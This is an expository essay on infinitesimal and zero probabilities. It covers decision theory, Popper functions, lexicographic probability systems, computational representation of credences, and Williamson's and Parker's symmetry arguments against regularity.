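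Selten gave mistakes, or "trembles", small real probabilities and let these shrink to zero. Hammond prefers infinitesimals because they handle independent mistakes easily. Suppose two players each make a mistake with infinitesimal probability ε, independently of each other. If exactly one of them has made a mistake, it is equally likely to be either. If the second player's mistakes have probability ε² instead, the first player is almost certainly to blame. Hammond shows that if each player's mistake has probability 0, the probability that the first player is to blame could be anything from 0 to 1, even given a full set of conditional probabilities for each player separately. He can settle the question with fractions of polynomials in ε, a smaller number system than the hyperreals.

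Real-valued mistake probabilities that shrink toward zero can settle it too. Mistakes with probabilities 1/n and 1/n² give the same answer in the limit as infinitesimal ones, and game theorists still use such limits. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) covers games in which players choose from infinitely many actions, where strategies can't always give positive probability to every set of histories that might matter. Its definition therefore tests the players' behavior only at certain sets of histories, called strategically relevant. An equilibrium is a limit of strategies that reach each of these sets with positive probability and get arbitrarily close to optimal play there.

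### Whether causal and evidential decision theory then agree

Taylor's limits translate easily into infinitesimals. Instead of a sequence of agents that explore less and less, we can imagine one agent with an infinitesimal credence in each action it expects not to take. It calculates conditional expected utilities by the ratio formula and takes their standard parts. Some decision theorists have gone on to argue that, with conditional credences like these, evidential and causal decision theory always give the same advice. Their argument has four assumptions:

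- The agent's credences fit its causal beliefs. One causal diagram represents both, and it includes the agent's strategy and the action that results. A strategy here can be a random mixture of actions.
- The agent gives every action a positive credence, which may be infinitesimal.
- The agent knows its own strategy, including the probability of each action.
- Nothing influences the action except through the strategy.

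In the kitten example, the parasite might affect the agent's strategy, but the agent knows its strategy and so has already taken that evidence into account. Suppose the strategy is to pet the kitten with probability 0.3. By the fourth assumption, only chance decides what the agent does next, so petting the kitten gives it no further evidence about whether it has the parasite. Then P(s | a) = P(s), and the two formulas give the same result. If the strategy is never to pet the kitten, the second assumption allows the same reasoning with an infinitesimal in place of 0.3.

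Each of the other assumptions can also be disputed. An agent with limited computing power may have causal beliefs that don't fit its credences. A strategy that remains best once the agent knows it has adopted it may not always exist, although Taylor's fixed-point theorem helps. The fourth assumption is the weakest, as even supporters of the argument accept. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program, far apart and with the same information, each choose an action. Anyone unsure what the programs will do should still be certain that they will do the same thing. Each program's action is therefore evidence about the other's, yet neither can cause the other. Supporters reply that an agent should think of itself as logically, rather than physically, controlling its copy's choice. That seems to make each choice a cause of the other, which a causal diagram without loops can't represent.

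Critics also question whether the hyperreals add anything, because the argument does not use the transfer principle and Taylor's sequences of real-valued credences already give the agent the conditional credences it needs. Popper functions, which take conditional probability as basic, would provide these conditional credences without limits or infinitesimals.

### When the conditional exists but misleads

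None of these methods determines what the conditional credences should be. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains an example in which two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma. For illustration, suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If an agent is certain that both will cooperate, then to evaluate defecting it needs a credence conditional on an action of probability 0. The paper considers a sequence of beliefs in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, where ε shrinks to 0. Given that the agent defects, its twin is certain to defect too, so defecting is worth 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, and the agent cooperates.

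We could also choose a sequence in which the agent defects alone with probability ε. Defecting is then worth 3, so the agent defects. Both sequences approach the same real-valued credences, in which both agents certainly cooperate, but they lead to opposite choices. Replacing the shrinking ε with an infinitesimal doesn't resolve this, because the agent must still decide which possibility gets it. For its main equilibrium concept, the paper assumes a separate probability distribution over how the agents might be related, and mixes it into the agents' beliefs with a weight that shrinks to zero. In the limit, this distribution alone determines the credences conditional on actions of probability 0.

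Taylor found that her own theory can fail in a similar way. In a comment on her post, she considers two agents that share the same payoff. The first can end the game with a payoff of 0 or hand over to the second, which chooses between 1/2 and 1. The second should clearly choose 1, but there is a stable outcome in which it chooses 1/2. Suppose the agents have these credences about what they will do:

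| The first agent | The second agent's choice | Credence | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| hands over | 1/2 | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 1/2 |
| ends the game | 1 | ε | 0 |
| hands over | 1 | ε² | 1 |
| ends the game | 1/2 | ε² | 0 |

Given that the second agent chooses 1, the expected payoff is ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε), which is infinitesimal. Given that it chooses 1/2, the expected payoff is almost 1/2, so it chooses 1/2. The first agent expects almost 1/2 from handing over and 0 from ending the game, so it hands over. Both agents follow their conditional expected utilities, and they lose half the available payoff because of a threat with an infinitesimal chance of being carried out. Taylor calls this a serious problem for sequential decisions and for games with shared payoffs.

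The trouble can arise with a single agent too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that evidential reasoning has a more serious defect than undefined conditional probabilities. Even when these probabilities are defined, they may reflect whatever could in fact cause the agent to take the action. Suppose a robot would turn left only if its circuits were damaged. Given that it turns left, it should expect to be damaged, so it may judge turning left to be disastrous even if the road to the left is better. This is true whether the chance of damage is infinitesimal or one in a million.

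*More on wagers for the perfectly rational* (Pruss 2026) gives a case in which filling in the missing conditional leads to the wrong choice. An agent must choose one of two wagers on a fair coin. The first pays on heads, $1 to a perfectly rational agent and $3 to any other. The second pays on tails, $2 to a perfectly rational agent and $1 to any other. For an agent that knows it is perfectly rational, the first wager is worth $0.50 and the second $1, so it should choose the second. But only an imperfect agent would choose the first, so conditional on choosing it, the agent is imperfect and can expect $1.50, which is more than $1. An infinitesimal credence in choosing the first wager would give the same answer, and so would the ordinary credence of an agent that is only 99% sure it is perfectly rational.

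According to Pruss, causal decision theory doesn't help here. To evaluate the first wager, a causal agent needs the expected payoff given that it is perfectly rational and chooses that wager. If perfectly rational agents never choose that wager, there is no possibility in which both conditions hold. Even a regular agent therefore gives the combination credence 0, so infinitesimals can't make the ratio formula work. Pruss suspects the underlying problem is determinism, since a perfectly rational agent's choices are fixed except when two options tie. He suggests that decision theory may apply only to agents with a non-zero credence in taking each of their options.

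## Ranking events of probability zero without infinitesimals

An agent needs credences conditional on something with credence 0 when it evaluates an action it is certain not to take, or when it learns something it gave credence 0. Lewis and Skyrms took this as a reason to require regularity. But an agent can instead treat conditional credences as basic, or keep an ordered list of ordinary probability functions. Both methods use only real numbers, which computers can handle more easily than hyperreals.

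### Evidence with credence zero

Easwaran reconstructs the argument from four premises:

1. A rational agent can learn any proposition it considers possible.
2. When it learns B, it replaces its credence in each A with P(A | B).
3. P(A | B) equals P(A ∩ B) / P(B), so it is undefined when P(B) = 0.
4. Learning something can't leave all of a rational agent's credences undefined.

It follows that a rational agent never has credence 0 in anything it considers possible. This argument concerns evidence with credence 0, whereas Lewis's stubbornness argument concerned hypotheses. Jeffrey conditionalization doesn't avoid the problem, because it uses P(A | B) too.

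Skyrms allowed that some changes of belief might need a rule other than conditionalization, but he thought we should identify them on epistemological grounds, not mathematical ones. Easwaran thinks the exceptions are unusual cases, such as giving up a former certainty. He therefore keeps the second premise and rejects the third. The ratio formula is only one account of conditional credence. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi proposed accounts that work when P(B) = 0, and so did Kolmogorov, a few chapters after stating the ratio formula. Without the third premise, the argument shows only that an agent needs some coherent way to update on any evidence it might receive.

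### Whether zero has to mean impossible

Easwaran suspects that most support for regularity comes from an argument that its defenders rarely state:

1. An agent considers anything possible more likely than a contradiction.
2. If a rational agent considers A more likely than B, then P(A) > P(B).
3. A contradiction has credence 0.

Anything possible must then have a credence above 0. Easwaran rejects the second premise because P describes only part of what an agent believes. A full description also includes the set of possibilities and the agent's conditional credences, either of which can distinguish an unlikely event from an impossible one.

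We can call A more likely than B if P(A) > P(B), or if A is true in every possibility where B is true and in some others. Endless heads is then more likely than a contradiction, since it is true in one possibility and the contradiction is true in none. Similarly, a dart is more likely to hit a line than a particular point on that line. But this definition doesn't rank two separate points against each other, or the line against a point off it.

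Conditional credences can rank those too. We can call A more likely than B if

P(A | A ∪ B) > P(B | A ∪ B),

where A ∪ B is the proposition that at least one of them is true. If A is possible and B is a contradiction, the two sides are 1 and 0. If A and B say that the dart hit two different points, both sides can be 1/2, which makes the points equally likely.

### Popper functions

A Popper function C assigns a real number C(A | B) from 0 to 1 to every pair of propositions. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, give four axioms:

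1. C(A | A) = 1.
2. For any fixed B, C(A | B) obeys the basic probability axioms as A varies, unless C(not-B | B) = 1.
3. C(A ∩ B | D) = C(A | D) × C(B | A ∩ D).
4. If C(A | B) = C(B | A) = 1, then C(D | A) = C(D | B) for every D.

The second axiom makes an exception for impossible propositions, given which everything has probability 1. The agent's ordinary credence in A is C(A | Ω), where Ω is the set of all possibilities. When C(A | D) is positive, dividing both sides of the third axiom by it gives the ratio formula. When C(A | D) is 0, the axiom reduces to 0 = 0 and doesn't constrain C(B | A ∩ D), which is therefore extra information about the agent.

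Suppose C gives points a and b probability 1/2 each, given that the dart hit one of them. Suppose also that a lies off a certain vertical line, and that C gives the line probability 1, given that the dart hit either the line or a. All three events have credence 0, but a and b are equally likely and the line is infinitely more likely than a. In general, two events have the same rank if each has positive probability given that at least one of them happens. Halpern proves that if A and B have the same rank, and so do B and D, then A and D do too. A Popper function therefore sorts possible events into ranks and compares events of the same rank by ordinary ratios.

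To save space, a designer might store conditional credences only for evidence the agent could actually receive. Halpern gives an example with four states in which this goes wrong. The agent can learn only that one of two particular states is actual, and its conditional credences imply that

- w₃ is twice as likely as w₁,
- w₁ and w₂ are equally likely,
- w₂ is twice as likely as w₄,
- w₃ and w₄ are equally likely.

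The first three comparisons make w₃ four times as likely as w₄, which contradicts the last. The third axiom would rule this out if the agent also had credences given all four states together, but it doesn't apply to pairs alone. Halpern shows that the problem can't arise for a game player with perfect memory, because each new observation divides a situation the player already knew about into separate cases.

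### Ordered lists of probability functions

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) represents an agent's beliefs with a lexicographic probability system, an ordered list of real-valued probability functions p₁, p₂, …, pₖ. The agent compares two acts by their expected utilities under p₁. If these are equal, it uses p₂, then p₃, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter at which they differ.

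One of their examples is a coin that can land heads, tails or on its edge. The first function gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each. The second gives heads and the edge 1/2 each. Consider three bets, with payoffs in units of utility:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Edge | Expected utility under p₁ | Expected utility under p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
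| z | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |

All three bets tie under p₁, so the agent compares them under p₂ and ranks z above x and x above y. If x paid 2.01 on heads, its expected utility under p₁ would be 1.005, and the agent would choose it over z even if z paid a million if the coin landed on its edge.

An infinitesimal gives the same ranking. Weighting p₁ by 1 − ε and p₂ by ε gives heads probability 1/2, tails 1/2 − ε/2 and the edge ε/2. The expected utilities are then 1 for x, 1 − ε/2 for y and 1 + ε/2 for z.

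When the agent learns something, it drops every function that assigns probability 0 to the evidence and conditionalizes the rest. If it learns that the coin didn't land heads, p₁ then assigns probability 1 to tails and p₂ assigns probability 1 to the edge. If it learns that the coin landed on its edge, it drops p₁ and uses p₂ alone.

The method also satisfies the dominance rule that kept real-valued agents from taking bets they could only lose. Suppose every state has positive probability under at least one function, and one act does at least as well as another in every state and better in some state s. The better act can't have a lower expected utility under any function, and it has a higher one under the first function that gives s positive probability, so the agent prefers it. For example, an agent with p₁ and p₂ would refuse to give away a bet on the edge, even though its first-level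 credence in the edge is 0.

Blume and colleagues derive such lists from the agent's preferences by weakening a standard assumption, the Archimedean axiom. Under this axiom, if x is better than y and y is better than z, a gamble between x and z is still better than y when the chance of z is small enough. The axiom fails if x is better than y only at the second level and z is worse than both at the first, because any positive real chance of z then makes the gamble worse than y. Blume and colleagues require the axiom only for acts that differ in a single state. They prove that the list never needs more functions than there are states.

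One consequence is that some bets have no exact equivalent. Suppose a die can land on a face or, far less probably, on an edge, and an agent puts the edges at the second level. It compares a bet that pays $1 if the die lands on face 2 or any edge with a bet that pays $v if it lands on face 1. It prefers the second bet if v is greater than 1 and the first bet if v is 1 or less, so no value of v makes it indifferent.

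### When the formalisms agree

With finitely many states, Popper functions correspond exactly to lists in which no state has positive probability under more than one function. Each function in such a list describes what the agent would believe after ruling out every state that has positive probability under an earlier one. The list for the coin doesn't meet this condition, because heads has positive probability under both functions.

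Lists with overlaps can express more than lists without them. Halpern's equivalence between ordered lists and infinitesimal probabilities covers bets with real payoffs, and it holds only if lists with overlaps are included. He turns a list of three functions into a single infinitesimal-valued function using the weights 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε². Every choice of the infinitesimal ε ranks these bets in the same way.

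Vann McGee argued in 1994 that Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities amount to the same thing. If we take the standard part of every conditional probability in a hyperreal-valued function, we get a Popper function, and McGee proved that every Popper function arises this way. But many hyperreal-valued functions yield the same Popper function, and Halpern shows that those functions can lead to different choices.

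In his example, one agent gives heads a credence of 1/2 + ε and tails 1/2 − ε, while another gives each exactly 1/2. Both yield the Popper function for a fair coin. The second agent is indifferent between $1 on heads and $1 on tails. The first prefers $1 on heads to $1 on tails, but prefers $1.01 on tails to either. No Popper function can represent the first agent's preferences, because it can't make heads more likely than tails without making it more likely by a positive real amount. An ordered list of probability functions can represent them if the first function gives heads and tails 1/2 each and the second gives heads 1.

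McGee's theorem guarantees that Popper functions and infinitesimal probabilities give the same conditional credences, up to an infinitesimal difference, but not that they lead to the same choices. A Popper function is enough for an agent that wants infinitesimals mainly to update on surprising evidence, but breaking ties between nearly equal credences requires an ordered list of probability functions or infinitesimals.

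Even lists can omit information about independence that infinitesimals preserve. Suppose an agent has credence ε that one sensor is faulty and credence ε that another is. If the faults are independent, its credence that both sensors are faulty is ε². Halpern compares this agent with one whose credence in a double fault is ε³, so the faults are not independent. Both agents rank all bets with real payoffs in the same way. But if a bet pays the infinite number 1/ε² for a double fault, its expected value is 1 for the first agent and only ε for the second, so the equivalence between lists and infinitesimals doesn't extend to infinite payoffs.

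### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, Popper functions and lists still match if both are countably additive. Wolfgang Spohn proved this in 1986 for lists that satisfy a suitable version of the no-overlap condition and may be infinitely long. Without countable additivity, they don't match for the fair lottery over the natural numbers.

Halpern credits the counterexample to Stalnaker. The Popper function gives every ticket credence 0, but given that one of two tickets wins, it gives each probability 1/2. Suppose some list of probability functions represented it. To match these conditional probabilities, the first function in the list that gives some finite set of tickets positive probability would have to give every ticket the same positive probability. No real-valued probability function can do that for infinitely many tickets.

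Halpern needs only one infinitesimal, ε, because he considers only sets that contain finitely many tickets or leave out finitely many. A set of n tickets gets probability nε, and a set that leaves out n tickets gets 1 − nε. The agent then prefers a bet on more tickets to a bet on fewer when both numbers are finite. This construction needs no ultrafilter, but it gives the agent no credence at all, not even zero, that the winning number is even, because there are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many odd numbers.

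Halpern concludes that infinitesimal probabilities are strictly more general than lists when there are infinitely many states. Every list has an infinitesimal-valued function that ranks bets with real payoffs the same way, but some infinitesimal-valued functions have no matching list. This is still true if both must be countably additive, under a definition of infinite sums that Halpern supplies for the infinitesimal case.

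Brickhill and Horsten extend McGee's result to the NAP theory. They prove that for every finitely additive Popper function, there is a regular NAP function whose conditional probabilities are infinitesimally close to it. The NAP function may need a different set of possibilities, because the theory doesn't allow one possibility to be infinitely less likely than another. When the Popper function describes finitely many basic states, they represent each state by infinitely many points. They then calculate probabilities from finite samples in which the number of points for a likelier rank exceeds the square of the number for a less likely one. As the samples grow, the ratio of the less likely rank's points to the likelier rank's becomes infinitesimal.

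They also prove that NAP probabilities without extra weights can be compared lexicographically. This doesn't contradict Halpern, because they expand each event's probability into its own, possibly infinite, list of terms instead of using one list of probability functions for all events. They call the three formalisms interchangeable "in a good sense", but accept that NAP functions make finer distinctions than Popper functions. Halpern's example shows that these distinctions can matter for an agent's choices.

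### What a computer can store

A program can store a finite ordered list as a table of real numbers, with at most as many rows as there are states. Popper functions can be stored even more compactly. If every state is possible, the program needs only each state's level and its probability within that level. For 20 states, it can calculate every conditional probability from 40 numbers, while a full table of conditional probabilities would have about a trillion entries.

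The second level matters only if the first level ties exactly, and rounding errors can break a tie. Suppose p₁ gives three states probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A bet that pays $1 if either of the first two states occurs should tie with a bet that pays $1 if the third occurs. But in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so the program would choose the first bet without using p₂. Storing the probabilities as exact fractions solves this. Treating nearly equal values as tied is riskier, because many negligible differences can add up to a large one, and the program's preferences might then form a cycle.

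A program can also calculate with ratios of polynomials in one infinitesimal ε. To compare (1 + 3ε) / (2 − ε²) with 1/2, it can multiply both by the positive number 2(2 − ε²), which gives 2 + 6ε and 2 − ε². The difference is 6ε + ε², and the coefficient of its lowest power of ε is positive, so the first number is larger. Conditionalization needs only multiplication and division, although the polynomials can grow longer with each update.

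Hyperreals are harder for a program to handle. It can represent some of them by code that generates their sequences, and it can add or multiply two of them by combining the code, but it can't always compare them. For any computer program, we can define a sequence whose nth term is 1 if the program is still running after n steps and 0 if it has stopped. This sequence represents 1 if the program never stops, and 0 if it does, because then all but finitely many terms are 0. A general method for telling these hyperreals apart would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

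Real numbers represented by code have a milder version of this problem. If two of them differ, calculating enough digits will show it, although no number of digits can confirm that they are equal. With hyperreals, no finite number of terms is enough even to distinguish 0 from 1. For a sequence such as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, whether it equals 0 or 1 also depends on an ultrafilter that nobody can write down. Easwaran notes that Popper functions and ordered lists, by contrast, can be defined constructively.

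### Accidental zeros

Even a program that starts with only positive real credences can end up with zeros, because computers store numbers with limited range. The smallest positive number in the 64-bit format is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. If a program calculates the probability of a run of heads by repeated halving, the result becomes exactly 0 at the 1,075th toss. Programmers call this underflow. In the 16-bit half-precision format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a credence of one in a hundred million becomes 0 when the program stores it.

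The program is then stubborn in Lewis's sense. If the weights of all its hypotheses underflow, updating requires dividing 0 by 0, which gives an error value instead of a credence. Rounding also causes trouble near 1, because the 64-bit format stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, so a program that calculates the credence in the opposite proposition by subtraction gets 0.

The usual remedy is to store the logarithm of each probability. The natural logarithm of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ is about −745, which is easy to store, and multiplying probabilities becomes adding logarithms. To turn the logarithms back into credences, the program subtracts the largest from all of them before converting them to weights. Suppose two hypotheses have log weights of −1000 and −1001. Both weights would underflow if the program calculated them directly. After the subtraction, the log weights are 0 and −1, so the weights are 1 and about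 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives credences of about 0.73 and 0.27.

Logarithms let an agent represent smaller real credences, but not infinitesimal ones. Every finite logarithm corresponds to a positive real probability, and negative infinity corresponds to 0. Moving tiny credences to the second level of an ordered list to avoid underflow would be a mistake, because a long run of heads could then no longer make a two-headed coin the more likely hypothesis.

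Several published systems calculate with infinitesimals directly. Martin Berz and Khodr Shamseddine used COSY INFINITY, a scientific computing program, to calculate in the Levi-Civita field, whose numbers are sums of powers of one infinitesimal, ε. The powers can be fractional, so the field includes √ε. Yaroslav Sergeyev's Infinity Computer uses powers of an infinite unit that he calls grossone. Vieri Benci and Marco Cococcioni's algorithmic numbers include fixed-length formats inspired by floating-point numbers.

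None of these systems needs an ultrafilter, but a computer can keep only finitely many terms of each number. If it drops everything beyond ε², it treats 1 and 1 + ε³ as equal and turns a credence of ε³ into 0, which is a kind of underflow. Keeping more terms postpones the problem, but if an agent repeatedly multiplies infinitesimal credences, for example to find the chance that many independent parts all fail, the product will eventually be too small for any fixed number of terms to represent.

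## The argument that symmetry forces probability zero

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that an endless run of heads from a fair coin must have probability exactly 0 in any number system, even one that includes infinitesimals. If he is right, infinitesimals fail in one of the main cases for which philosophers adopted them.

### A number equal to half of itself

Take again the fair coin tossed once a second forever. Let H₁ be the event that every toss lands heads, and H₂ the event that every toss from the second onward lands heads. Williamson's argument then has four steps:

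1. H₁ happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and H₂ happens. The coin is fair and the tosses are independent, so P(H₁) = 1/2 × P(H₂).
2. H₁ and H₂ are the same kind of event, an endless run of heads at one toss per second. H₂ just starts a second later. So P(H₁) = P(H₂).
3. Substituting P(H₁) for P(H₂) in the first equation gives P(H₁) = 1/2 × P(H₁).
4. Only 0 equals half of itself, so P(H₁) = 0.

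The dispute is about step 2. The algebra in steps 3 and 4 works for hyperreals as well as real numbers, and defenders of infinitesimals usually accept step 1. On Ord's account, for example, P(H₁) is 1/2^ω and P(H₂) is twice that, 2/2^ω.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, identifies the premise behind the argument, that the two events must have the same probability because they are isomorphic. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching that preserves structure. Williamson matches the first toss with the second, the second with the third, and so on, which keeps the coin, the order of the tosses and the time between them the same.

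He supports the premise by adding a second, identical coin, whose first toss happens at the same time as the first coin's second toss. An endless run of heads on the second coin should be as likely as H₁, because the second coin's tosses repeat the same experiment a second later. It should also be as likely as H₂, because from that moment the two identical coins are tossed at the same times. H₁ and H₂ should therefore be equally likely.

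Fairness and independence alone don't establish step 2. Both events have probability 0 under Kolmogorov's axioms, but these include countable additivity, which defenders of infinitesimals reject. Parker (2018), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, instead derives the step from two assumptions about physics:

- The laws of physics are the same at every place and time.
- The chance of an event depends only on those laws and on the local circumstances, described without naming particular times, places or objects.

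If both are true, two events that differ only in when and where they happen have the same chance. The argument extends to credences through Lewis's Principal Principle, which is roughly the rule that an agent that knows an event's chance should have a credence in the event equal to that chance.

### Three replies

Ruth Weintraub answered in 2008 that the events do differ physically, because the tosses in H₂ are only some of the tosses in H₁. Parker's earlier paper, *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (2012), reports her further suggestion that they might differ in duration. Heating a rod for less time has less effect, and H₂ could count as shorter than H₁ because it starts later. But this requires an unusual notion of duration, since both runs go on forever.

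In his first reply, in 2017, Howson argued that the events are not isomorphic in the formal model, where each possibility is a complete infinite sequence of heads and tails and an event is a set of such sequences. H₁ contains only HHHH…, while H₂ contains both HHHH… and THHH…, so their members can't be matched one-to-one.

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers hold that H₁ must be less probable than H₂ because H₁ is a proper part of H₂. They call this the Euclidean principle, after Euclid's axiom that the whole is greater than the part. The principle follows from regularity. If B contains every possibility in A and some others, regularity gives those others positive probability, so P(B) is greater than P(A).

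They explain what they think went wrong in Williamson's argument with a simpler case. In a fair lottery over the natural numbers, each ticket has probability 1/ω. Suppose someone removes one ticket before the draw. Conditionalizing on that ticket not winning raises the probability of each other ticket to

(1/ω) / (1 − 1/ω) = 1/(ω − 1).

But we can renumber the remaining tickets so that there is again one for each natural number, and each ticket should then apparently have probability 1/ω again. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers reply that the numbers label the original tickets in the first calculation and the remaining tickets in the second. A ticket can have probability 1/(ω − 1) under one labeling and 1/ω under the other without contradiction.

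They think Williamson switches labelings in the same way. H₁ has probability 1/2^ω if we count tosses from the first, and H₂ has that probability if we start a new count at the second toss. But step 1 compares the two events under a single count, and under a single count H₂ is twice as probable as H₁.

### Parker's answer

Parker objects that these replies concern the mathematical model, whereas step 2 is about the coins. Williamson matches physical tosses with one another, and this matching exists however anyone represents the tosses as sets. If the two physical assumptions are true, an accurate model must give H₁ and H₂ the same probability under a single count, which no regular model can do.

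He adds that H₂ contains two sequences only because the model also records the first toss, which is irrelevant to H₂. Similarly, we could split winning the lottery into two cases, winning and having tuna for lunch or winning and not having it, but that wouldn't make winning a different kind of event.

Parker also finds a gap in the ticket example. Taking a ticket out of the urn is different from learning that it lost, so conditionalization may not give the right probabilities for the new draw. Regularity implies that removing the ticket raises the other tickets' total probability from just below 1 to exactly 1, but without countable additivity, it doesn't follow that any particular ticket becomes more likely to win.

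This seems enough to show that Williamson didn't confuse two models, but the premise is still open to doubt. Suppose an agent can choose between a free $1 bet on H₁ and one on H₂. The second bet pays whenever the first does, and also if the coin lands tails on the first toss and heads on every later one. An agent that follows the dominance rule should choose the second bet, even if it has credence 0 in both events. So even someone who accepts Williamson's conclusion can treat the events differently without giving them different probabilities.

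Someone who wants to keep regularity can reject one of the two physical assumptions. According to Parker, Thomas Hofweber rejects the second. Hofweber considers it a conceptual truth that an event with chance 0 doesn't happen, and he denies that the chances of infinitely many independent events always determine the chance that they all happen. Parker thinks keeping regularity isn't worth this, because the chance of a run of heads would then depend on more than the laws and the local circumstances.

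Parker argues that a more moderate defense of regularity, which gives it up only where a symmetry argument applies, is unstable. Suppose that for some lottery machine, removing a ticket rescales the other tickets' chances, so the ticket argument works and regularity fails. Now add a detector that switches to a different selection mechanism if a ticket is missing. The ticket argument doesn't apply to the new machine. But when all the tickets are present, it works exactly like the old one, so it would be strange if its chances were regular.

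### The fair spinner

Williamson's example requires infinitely many tosses, so one could reply that time symmetry applies only to finite processes. Parker's second argument needs only one spin of a pointer, which comes to rest at a random point on the rim of a disk. Choose any point p₀ on the rim. Let p₁ be the point one radian (about 57 degrees) counterclockwise from p₀, p₂ the point one radian further on, and so on forever. A full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational, so no two of these points coincide. Now let

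C₀ = {p₀, p₁, p₂, …} and C₁ = {p₁, p₂, p₃, …}.

Rotating C₀ by one radian gives C₁. If the spinner is perfectly symmetric, rotating a set doesn't change the probability that the pointer stops in it, so P(C₀) = P(C₁). But C₀ consists of C₁ and the extra point p₀, so by additivity,

P(C₀) = P({p₀}) + P(C₁).

Therefore P({p₀}) = 0. Since p₀ could be any point on the rim, every point has probability 0. As with the coin, this holds even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

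The argument requires an angle at which the points never repeat. If each step were 90 degrees, the points would repeat after four steps, and rotating the set would leave it unchanged. A dartboard version replaces each point on the rim with the line from the center to that point. A regular probability function must then assign a higher probability to the dart landing on the original set of lines than on the rotated set, however bad the thrower's aim.

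A defender of the Euclidean principle would expect C₀ to be more probable than C₁, because C₁ is a proper part of C₀. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that the asymmetry also affects sets that don't overlap. Cutting the rim at p₀ and laying it flat turns it into the interval from 0 to 1. A rotation by one radian then moves most points right by 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Points in the last 0.159 of the interval would go past the end, so they move left by about 0.841 instead.

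Next, we can divide C₀ into finitely many pieces, each less than 0.159 wide and made up of points that all move in the same direction. Each piece then moves far enough that it doesn't overlap its old position. If every piece kept its probability, P(C₀) would equal P(C₁), which regularity rules out. So at least one piece differs in probability from its shifted copy, even though the two have the same shape and no points in common.

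Weintraub's reply doesn't help here, since neither set contains the other. Giving every point the same infinitesimal probability doesn't help either. Reflections cause the same problem. Any shift is equivalent to two successive reflections, so if a shift changes a set's probability, at least one of the reflections must also change some set's probability.

The spinner argument has a weakness that the coin argument lacks. Parker acknowledges that no standard physical principle guarantees that a perfectly symmetric spinner could exist. A defender of regularity can say that every spinner favors some sets over their rotations by an infinitesimal amount, which no experiment could detect. But Benci and colleagues want probability theory to cover a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets because such a lottery is conceivable, and a perfectly symmetric spinner seems at least as easy to conceive.

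### Which model fits the process

Bottazzi and Katz respond that Parker himself confuses a physical process with a model of it. Matching each toss with the next assumes that the tosses are numbered 1, 2, 3, …. But we can also model a vast number of tosses as an infinite hypernatural number N of tosses, all happening at once. The probability that all N coins land heads is 1/2^N. Leaving one coin out gives 1/2^(N−1), which is twice as large. The same happens with ten coins, where we don't expect the two probabilities, 1/1,024 and 1/512, to be equal.

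This answer is good if the endless sequence stands for a very large but finite number of tosses, but less convincing if there really is one toss for every natural number. An agent that isn't certain that time will end may consider such a sequence possible, and its credence that every toss lands heads would then have to be zero or infinitesimal. Williamson's argument would apply to that credence regardless of which model suits large finite collections.

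Bottazzi and Katz model the spinner with a hyperfinite set of points, which has an infinite hypernatural number N of members but behaves in many ways like a finite set. The set can include every real point on the rim, and each member gets probability 1/N.

Finite sets show why some symmetry is lost. A set of 12 equally spaced points on a circle is unchanged by a rotation of 30 degrees. But no non-empty finite set is unchanged by a rotation of one radian, because repeating the rotation keeps producing new points. Similarly, some hyperfinite sets are unchanged by rotation through any rational fraction of a full turn, but Bottazzi and Katz prove that none is unchanged by rotation through all real angles.

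More symmetry is possible for arcs. If each arc includes its starting point but not its endpoint, a suitable hyperfinite set gives all arcs of the same length exactly the same probability. A quarter of the rim then has probability exactly 1/4, wherever it starts. But this result doesn't extend to sets with a total length of zero, such as C₀, and Parker's argument uses those sets.

Bottazzi and Katz also address the charge, made by Pruss and others, that the usual requirements leave infinitesimal probabilities underdetermined. They show that real-valued models of the spinner aren't unique either. The standard model measures the probability of a set by its length as a fraction of the rim. It gives every point a probability, gives equal arcs equal probabilities and is unaffected by rotation. If we assume the axiom of choice, many other models also meet these three conditions. They agree with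 the standard model wherever it assigns a probability, but they also assign probabilities to sets too irregular to have a length.

Many hyperfinite models are regular, give every set a probability, give equal probability to sets with equally many members, and differ from length by at most an infinitesimal. Bottazzi and Katz conclude that physical intuition doesn't single out one model, whether real-valued or hyperfinite. They can get a unique real-valued model by considering only points, arcs and finite combinations of them. This model has a regular counterpart with the same symmetry for arcs, but the counterpart depends on the choice of hyperfinite set.

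The two kinds of non-uniqueness don't seem equally serious. If we also require countable additivity, all the real-valued models agree about every arc, every point and C₀. They can disagree only about sets without a length, and proving that such sets exist requires some form of the axiom of choice. Regular models can disagree even about the probability of a single point.

### Whether a finite agent faces the choice

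If every point on the rim is possible, and C₀, C₁ and p₀ all have probabilities, the spinner's probabilities can't be both regular and fully symmetric. Full symmetry requires giving every point probability 0, including the one where the pointer stops. If the probabilities are regular instead, some sets must be slightly more probable than their rotated copies, even if nothing about the spinner seems to favor them.

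An agent that learns about the spinner through a digital sensor can have credences that are both regular and symmetric without using infinitesimals. Suppose the sensor divides the rim into 4,096 equal arcs and reports which one contains the pointer. The agent can give each reading a credence of 1/4,096. Every reading then has positive credence, and rotating the disk by any whole number of arcs leaves the credences unchanged.

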